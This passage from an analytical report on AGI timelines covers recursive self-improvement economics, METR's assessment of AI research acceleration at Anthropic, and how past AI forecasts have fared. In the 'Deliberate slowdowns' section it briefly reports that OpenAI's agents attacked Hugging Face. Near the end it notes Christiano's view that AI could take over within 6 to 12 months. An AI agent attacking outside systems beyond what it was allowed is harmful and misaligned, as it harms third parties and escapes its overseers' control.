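ARC Prize's next benchmark could help separate general ability from targeted practice. The most informative scores will come from models whose training ended before anyone outside ARC Prize knew the benchmark's contents. If those models do well immediately, they have general ability that carries over to new kinds of problem. If scores start near zero and catch up within a year, targeted practice becomes the more likely explanation. ARC Prize would need to test the models with both harnesses, because testing Astra with only the Standard one would have missed much of what it could do.

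Robots could provide evidence about LeCun's objection. If outside testers confirmed that a language model controlling a robot could handle unfamiliar objects in a real kitchen, it would be hard to argue that such models can't acquire a working understanding of the physical world. If models kept improving in simulation but failed in real kitchens, that would support him. Fable 5.2's results in simulation already count somewhat against the strongest version of his claim.

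The claim that current methods can't reach AGI may never be settled, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a current method. If a system in 2029 did nearly all cognitive work and consisted of a language model with a searchable memory, a code interpreter and weekly retraining, Marcus could say the system needed the additions he had asked for, while Anthropic could say it had scaled up what it already had.

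## Whether AI-assisted research could close the remaining gaps

An AI that was good only at AI research could still lead to AGI if it designed systems more versatile than itself, so many people who expect AGI in 2027 aren't much troubled that current models misread screens or forget what a client told them last month. Their forecast requires an AI company to automate the work of its own researchers, who do nearly everything at a computer, and then to set a large number of these automated researchers to work on memory, continual learning and reliability. It doesn't require anyone to teach a model nursing or insurance law next year.

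AI might also keep improving on AI research benchmarks without improving at a broader range of valuable work, a possibility that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for. An AI company has no records of how a particular hospital runs its wards, and its AI researchers couldn't work that out by reasoning alone. A new nurse doesn't know it on the first day either, but learns it on the job. The AI researchers would have to invent a system that learns a workplace about as efficiently as a new employee does. That might take years of trials in real workplaces, or one good idea and a month of experiments.

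### One turn of the research loop

People define recursive self-improvement differently. In a July note on the economics paper, METR (2026) points out that some writers count any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, or research without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest meaning, an AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says the company has not yet achieved this. Someone who says that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean only that researchers get useful help from AI.

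One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose an idea to test.
2. They write the code.
3. They run experiments, usually on small models.
4. They interpret the results and judge whether the idea would also work in a much larger model.
5. The company trains a new model with the ideas that survived.
6. Researchers use the new model in the next turn.

Coding has changed the most. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI have cut some work on experimental tools from several days to one. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But more computing power had become available at the same time, so the increase wasn't due to agents alone.

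People still choose most of the research ideas. High-level planning remained a rare use of agents at OpenAI through August. Infobae reports that the company's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with the Codex agent, and one said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest AI has begun to contribute to the choice of ideas in at least one area.

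Suppose an experiment takes a researcher 30 days: 3 to choose the idea, 12 to write the code, 10 to wait for it to run and 5 to interpret the results. If AI makes the coding six times as fast, the total falls to 20 days, a speed-up of 1.5. If AI makes everything except the waiting six times as fast, the total falls to about 13 days, a speed-up of 2.25. The total cannot fall below 10 days, however fast the other work gets, because the experiment still has to run.

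Agents can work on other ideas while they wait for results, but then the company runs more experiments at once and needs more chips. The company could also choose better experiments. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better judgement raises that to one in five, progress doubles on the same chips. Good judgement is therefore most valuable when computing power is scarce, but it is one of the things AI still does badly.

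Some experiments also have to happen in order. If the next decision depends on a week-long training run, a million AI researchers will have to wait as long as one would. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that shortages of people and money have usually held technology back more than the need to do work in order has. But if automation made research labour grow extremely fast, a company's ability to use all of it in parallel would matter much more.

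### How far labour can replace computing power

AI can supply a company with far more research labour, but it can't supply chips nearly as quickly. How much the extra labour helps depends on how easily it can take the place of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Giving both inputs equal weight, research output *Y* is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac1\sigma$$

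where *L* is labour and *C* is computing power, both relative to today. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* times *C*. The table keeps computing power fixed and increases only labour:

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

The effect of adding AI researchers depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is 0.5, a company could add any number of AI researchers and never more than double its output, but if σ is 2, the same researchers could set off an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on four AI companies. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of the analysis, but not in another that allowed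 for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. The historical data can't settle the question, partly because no company in the past had AI researchers to add.

### When speed-ups compound

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with three quantities: how much a better model raises research productivity, how much harder each further improvement is to find, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. Suppose, for example, that a company needs six months to develop a new generation of model. Each generation makes research 1.5 times as productive, but the next one takes 1.2 times as much work. The second generation then takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8. The table compares this case with some less favourable ones.

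| Assumption | Time for the sixth generation | Time for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity rises 1.5-fold each time, work 1.2-fold | 2.0 months | 22 months |
| The same, but experiments and training always take at least 2 months | 3.3 months | 27 months |
| The same as the top row, but productivity stops at 2.25 times its original level because people must choose the ideas | 6.6 months | 31 months |
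| Productivity and work both rise 1.5-fold | 6.0 months | 36 months |
| Productivity rises 1.5-fold, work 1.8-fold | 14.9 months | 60 months |

If human judgement becomes the limit, progress speeds up for a while and then slows, until the sixth generation takes longer than the first. But for the first three generations, or nearly 15 months, this company's progress would look exactly like progress that keeps accelerating. A year of faster progress alone is therefore not enough to tell the two apart.

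To gauge the strength of the feedback around the whole loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of its steps. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. As an invented example, suppose a 1% better model adds 1.5% to effective research labour, and 1% more labour makes the next model 0.4% better. The product is 0.6, so a 10% improvement leads to another 6%, then another 3.6%, and the total approaches 25%. That is two and a half times the original improvement, but each round is smaller than the one before. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger.

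In September 2026, their rough calculation suggested that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Two of them work at METR, and in the July note they call the paper's estimates very loose. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data or computing power and skills that help only with research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

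### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the loop at a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

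METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. Press reports have quoted several different ranges for the result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives some that are easy to confuse with METR's overall conclusion:

| Speed relative to the earlier pace | What the figure means |
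|---|---|
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of AECI since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The estimates from different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR includes other companies' models |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement, which also uses evidence that the public can't see; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes 80% of the present acceleration to AI, but other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps people and does little on its own, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's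 Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data, new ideas, or computing power for experiments or training. It found no significant evidence of such a limit, but it changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it learned more and isn't confident in its present view.

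Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and its own team disagreed about it. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes would help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

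Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, so it had a motive to appear to be pulling ahead. However, METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR therefore probably did not simply accept an exaggerated story from Anthropic.

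### How broad the acceleration is

METR's headline figure applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have doubled. If it hasn't, AI could be speeding up the kind of research that raises scores on well-specified tasks, which is the narrow improvement Cunningham and colleagues describe.

The figure also depends on Anthropic's earlier pace. METR thinks the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later improvement look like a larger acceleration. This may partly explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A speed-up of 1.4 would still matter, but a milestone four years away at the old pace would arrive in just under three years instead of two.

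A single big jump can also look like a lasting increase in pace. If a company's models usually gain 15 points a year and one lucky breakthrough adds another 10, they gain 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, and then return to gaining 15. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined this possibility in the spring. Anthropic's models had followed a straight line on its index until Claude Mythos Preview jumped above that line. If the pace changed with Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier pace.

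Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it. The scores suggest that Anthropic kept up the faster pace for several more months. They don't clearly show the pace rising, because the ratio estimated in November was almost the same as the one from the spring. A runaway loop would eventually push that ratio well above 2. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again, and says it may have given this evidence too little weight.

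OpenAI's figures look much less dramatic. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the difference could come from the choice of tests or models.

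Agents' working time per OpenAI researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. The simplest sceptical reading is that each point on the index now takes much more research effort than before, and that the agents mostly help OpenAI keep up its earlier pace. But research takes time to result in a finished model, so most of the effect of October's agents wouldn't be visible yet. If OpenAI's rate is still near 16 points in mid-2027, this delay will no longer explain the lack of acceleration.

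If Anthropic gained 29 points in a year and OpenAI 16, Anthropic gained about nine months on its rival. Their public models don't look that far apart on most benchmarks. Anthropic may have started behind, or it may be keeping its best models for internal use. The two companies also calculate their indexes differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

An industry can even seem to accelerate when none of its companies do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* showed this for revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. Capability indexes that follow whichever company is ahead can show the same effect when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

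### How much faster the researchers are working

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, thinks people have underestimated what a doubling implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the pace of progress to the productivity of researchers:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. AI has sped up only the algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
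- Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. She guesses tenfold in total.

A tenfold increase in labour here means that each researcher effectively has ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't achieve this, because they would have to coordinate. Cotra notes that her number agrees well with what Anthropic's staff told METR. In interviews and informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had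 reported with Mythos 5 a few months before.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any large number that the employees reported would have matched some reasonable version of Cotra's calculation. The second step gives 8 to 27 times if labour counts for a third of the research behind new algorithms instead of half, and about 3 to 5 times if labour counts for two-thirds.

The employees' estimates also have problems, partly because "productive" could mean either working faster or producing more value. In a separate survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people reported a median speed-up of 3 times from AI but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. That same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that the company had drawn conclusions from a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and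 had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Polls on Slack are hardly more rigorous than that survey.

Code output suggests a smaller but still large gain. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this increase that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The result held in every economic model he tried. He stresses that this is his own view and that some of his METR colleagues disagree. His estimate is a minimum for the spring, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's number for October.

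Sceptics who predicted much less need to account for the difference. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold increase in labour very unlikely, and said that believing in it would radically shorten the author's timelines. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. People who changed their minds after looking at the internal data deserve more attention than people who already believed in the acceleration.

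Cotra warns in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Under her assumptions, doubling the original pace of progress takes nine times the original labour. Doubling it again, to four times the original pace, would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, which takes 49 times the original labour. That is more than five times the labour needed for the first doubling, even if ideas get no harder to find.

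Still, labour could grow that quickly. If AI's contribution to labour doubled every four months, roughly as the staff reports suggest, it would grow fivefold in about ten months, and Anthropic would reach four times its old pace in the autumn of 2027. If it doubled every eight months instead, Anthropic would reach that pace in the summer of 2028. Whether automated research closes the remaining gaps in 2027 therefore depends on how fast AI is becoming more useful to researchers. The best public evidence on this is a couple of informal polls at one company.

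Cotra reports that in November Anthropic told prospective investors it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it. But Anthropic can pass it while people still supply every important idea, and the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research could stall soon afterwards for lack of better ideas.

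### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies or governments may also decide to slow the research down. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security and monitoring. According to OpenAI, the effort its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because it moved staff from other projects.

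On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to what its own risk assessors have, and let them publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). The evaluators can warn the public about a training run but can't stop it.

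None of this had visibly slowed Anthropic by late October. METR still judged that the company was improving its models at twice the old rate, and Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October.

A complete halt of three months would delay a milestone by about three months. That matters for a forecast about a single year, because it would move the arrival of an AI able to take over all AI research from October 2027 to January 2028. Six months at half speed would also set a company back three months, or perhaps less if its researchers use the time to prepare experiments while new chips arrive. A pause by one company may have little effect on when the milestone is first reached. If the leader stops for a year and its closest rival is four months behind, the world's first such system would arrive only four months late.

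The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, so an overall probability has to allow for one. Companies are more likely to slow down when progress is fast and frightening, so multiplying the forecast by the average chance of no slowdown gives too high a figure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that progress is fast enough for AI to take over AI research in 2027. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown long enough to push this into 2028 is 40% if progress is that fast, and 10% if it is slower. The chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027 is then 60% times the 60% chance of no such slowdown, or 36%. Using the average chance of a slowdown, 28%, would give 43%.

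## How past forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes. But many AGI forecasters have also made predictions whose outcomes are now known, about test scores, company revenues and changes in particular jobs. Most of them underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while several famous predictions about real work gave dates that were much too early.

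### Test scores

The LEAP panel consists of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists expected. AI passed that level a year early, and the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

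The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The jump is less dramatic than it seems, because the test had only 15 problems. According to a note beneath the post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, which together made three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models had solved between them. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, presumably on a different set of problems. That score would make the forecast look even worse.

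In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

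The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, though the METR chart that Naam reproduced in November shows about 4 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours, as METR's average curve implies, AI reached the experts' 2030 milestone within five months of the survey.

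Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so a similar improvement from 10% would lead to 20%, not 12%.

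The same pattern appeared in an older tournament, which began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities they had given to what eventually happened. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three language benchmarks, the average probabilities given to the actual outcomes were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for AI experts. The forecasters expected green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than those technologies did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

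One group did well. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median of the 421 forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
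| SWE-bench Verified | Programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For 2025, they predicted a higher FrontierMath score than most of the LEAP panel, asked later, expected by the end of 2026. Within the group, those who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as those who expected them earlier, so the results do not show that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better.

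### Open problems in mathematics

The largest errors were in forecasts about unsolved mathematics problems. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an important one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert was less sceptical, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. Todd's own forecast was 7% by the end of 2027.

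In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which clearly meets LEAP's wording. It may not meet the stricter AI Impacts wording, because a person directed the work, but wording is unlikely to explain a 28-year error. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Money, work and public opinion

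The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

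Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but they may be using it either to help employees or to replace them. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no big effect on GDP or employment by now. The AI Digest's group overestimated public concern. It expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

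Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is large, since even a group that expected very fast progress underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

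In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that quantities such as benchmark scores and revenue had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Todd cites a later estimate by the group of 70–90% and considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The individual predictions behind the overall score fared very differently. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The estimate of how much AI speeds up work did much worse, scoring 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about how large the speed-up was, rather than how quickly it was growing. The grader also said that a score of 80%, which some readers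 had taken to be for revenue, was an average of the scores for revenue and company valuation. Combining the same predictions differently could give a noticeably different overall pace.

The formal grading covers only what the scenario predicted for 2025. The scenario's most important claims, about AI taking over research and then becoming superintelligent, concern 2027. They depend on AI speeding up its own development, which mattered little in the graded part. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its predicted speed, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 90%, they would happen in spring 2028.

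Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, also predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A similar scorecard for the essay, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of his main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would decline.

### Predictions that came too early

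AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four well-known predictions as missed. They deserve different verdicts.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told people to stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Between 2014 and 2023 the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage, which anyone who followed his advice made worse. The Ledger counts the prediction as wrong because radiologists kept their jobs. But Hinton was talking about performance, not employment, and a program could read some kinds of scan very well without reducing the need for radiologists. He was still wrong if he meant that deep learning would do the whole job better.

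The clearest failure is Elon Musk's March 2024 prediction on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". In September 2025, professionals still outperformed the best model on more than half of the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of well-defined office tasks.

Sam Altman made a more careful forecast in *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025. He wrote that in 2025 we "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". It seems fairer to call this half right than a miss. Many programmers did start working with agents that year, so the first part was roughly right. There is little evidence that agents materially changed companies' output in 2025, and METR's trial with tools from early that year found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The word "may" also makes the forecast almost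 impossible to refute.

Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that within three to six months we would be in a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". By September, AI wasn't writing 90% of the world's code. In October he said that it was doing so inside Anthropic and at some other companies, but he hadn't limited his original prediction to them. Writing 90% of the code is also much less than doing 90% of a programmer's work.

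When a company leader says that something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in 6 to 18. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, about 21 months ahead. Multiplying that by one to three, as Todd's rule does, gives a range from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2030. The rule comes from short-term predictions, mostly about skills that AI was already acquiring, so it may underestimate the delay for something as broad as "powerful AI".

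### Selection and incentives

The Ledger records one hit out of five settled predictions, but it deliberately collects the most famous ones. Predictions become famous because they are extreme, and extreme predictions fail more often. People also enjoy repeating the ones that failed. The *State of AI Report* offers a fairer sample because it grades every prediction it makes. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The most recent ten did worse, with two hits, five partly right and three misses, according to Lee. These grades are self-assigned, though they require every condition of a prediction to hold. The record is still weak evidence about the report's "AGI 2027" prediction, because the other forecasts were mostly about much smaller events.

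The only forecast the Ledger counts as correct is Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of the Olympiad gold medal, made in a bet with the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had only put the chance at more than 16%, compared with Christiano's 8%. He deserves credit for giving the higher probability, but he hadn't said the medal was likely. Grading forecasts only as right or wrong leaves out how likely each forecaster thought the outcome was.

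Company leaders have a strong motive to predict rapid progress, since such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". But company leaders also see models months before the public does and know what their companies plan to train next, which could explain why their predictions came closer to recent results than those of most independent forecasters.

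Other forecasters have motives too. A critic who has said for years that neural networks will fail has something to lose by changing his mind. Someone who writes a dramatic scenario gets more readers than someone who expects AGI in 2050. An academic may fear looking naive. These motives can suggest the likely direction of forecasters' errors, but the record of past forecasts is a better guide to their size.

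### Current long-range forecasts

| Forecast | When collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | December 2024 | 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 26 July 2026 | August 2028 for "weakly general AI"; October 2032 for the first general AI |
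| Cybernews survey of researchers | 1 to 9 October 2026 | 47% say AGI exists or is at most two years away |

The LEAP median for AGI is later than it looks because it assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only around 2057. The panel also predicted when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after someone builds it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another LEAP question for asking how panellists would vote instead of what will happen. A commenter replies that such questions can help people answer honestly when their own opinion might embarrass them.

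AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") gives the forecast dates from each round as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The latest round drew on 1,580 researchers, about 10% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

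As in the 2023 round, the answers are inconsistent. The date for automating every occupation, 2098, was again decades later than the date for every task, 2042. The date for AI solving a major mathematical problem was 2054, 12 years after the date for every task, even though solving such a problem is one of those tasks. These inconsistencies make the survey weak evidence about any particular year.

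The date has moved earlier in every round, which is still informative. If researchers had taken all the available evidence into account each time, new evidence should have moved their answers later about as often as earlier. They have probably been slow to adjust, and a survey taken today would presumably give a date before 2042.

The Metaculus dates are much earlier, partly because the two questions have less demanding criteria. Each requires an AI to pass a set of tests, and the harder set includes having a robot assemble a model car. Passing both sets wouldn't show that AI could do nearly all cognitive work.

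LEAP's next survey, in May and June 2026, was about harm from AI, not AGI dates (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The Cybernews survey is newer but covers only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") reports that 22% of them think AGI already exists, defined as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Another 24% expect it within two years and 19% within three to five. Yet 52% think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some respondents must expect that breakthrough very soon.

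All of these surveys predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Individuals have reacted to it, including Christiano, the more cautious party to the Olympiad bet. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. No large survey has yet shown whether most researchers moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and concluded that none were especially reliable and that they neither rule AGI in nor rule it out before 2030.

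### Whether short-term skill carries over

The 2022 tournament gives some reason to doubt that the people who best predicted the last few years would also be better at forecasting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. That result concerns catastrophes, not the date of AGI, and most of the tournament's 172 questions are still open. Participants also forecast AGI itself. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and domain experts gave 9%.

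Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, and even the median of their forecasts didn't clearly beat it. The program did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. Its forecasts also covered only a few years. Its success is therefore weak support for extending METR's trend line into 2027. Forecasting AGI from a trend line also requires deciding what point on the line would count as AGI, which the trend doesn't determine.

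AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Researchers still don't know how quickly that skill declines on less ordinary questions. AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it on "if this happens, what follows" questions about a year earlier. An AGI forecast contains several such questions, including how much research would speed up if AI wrote all the code.

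### What errors about benchmarks imply for AGI

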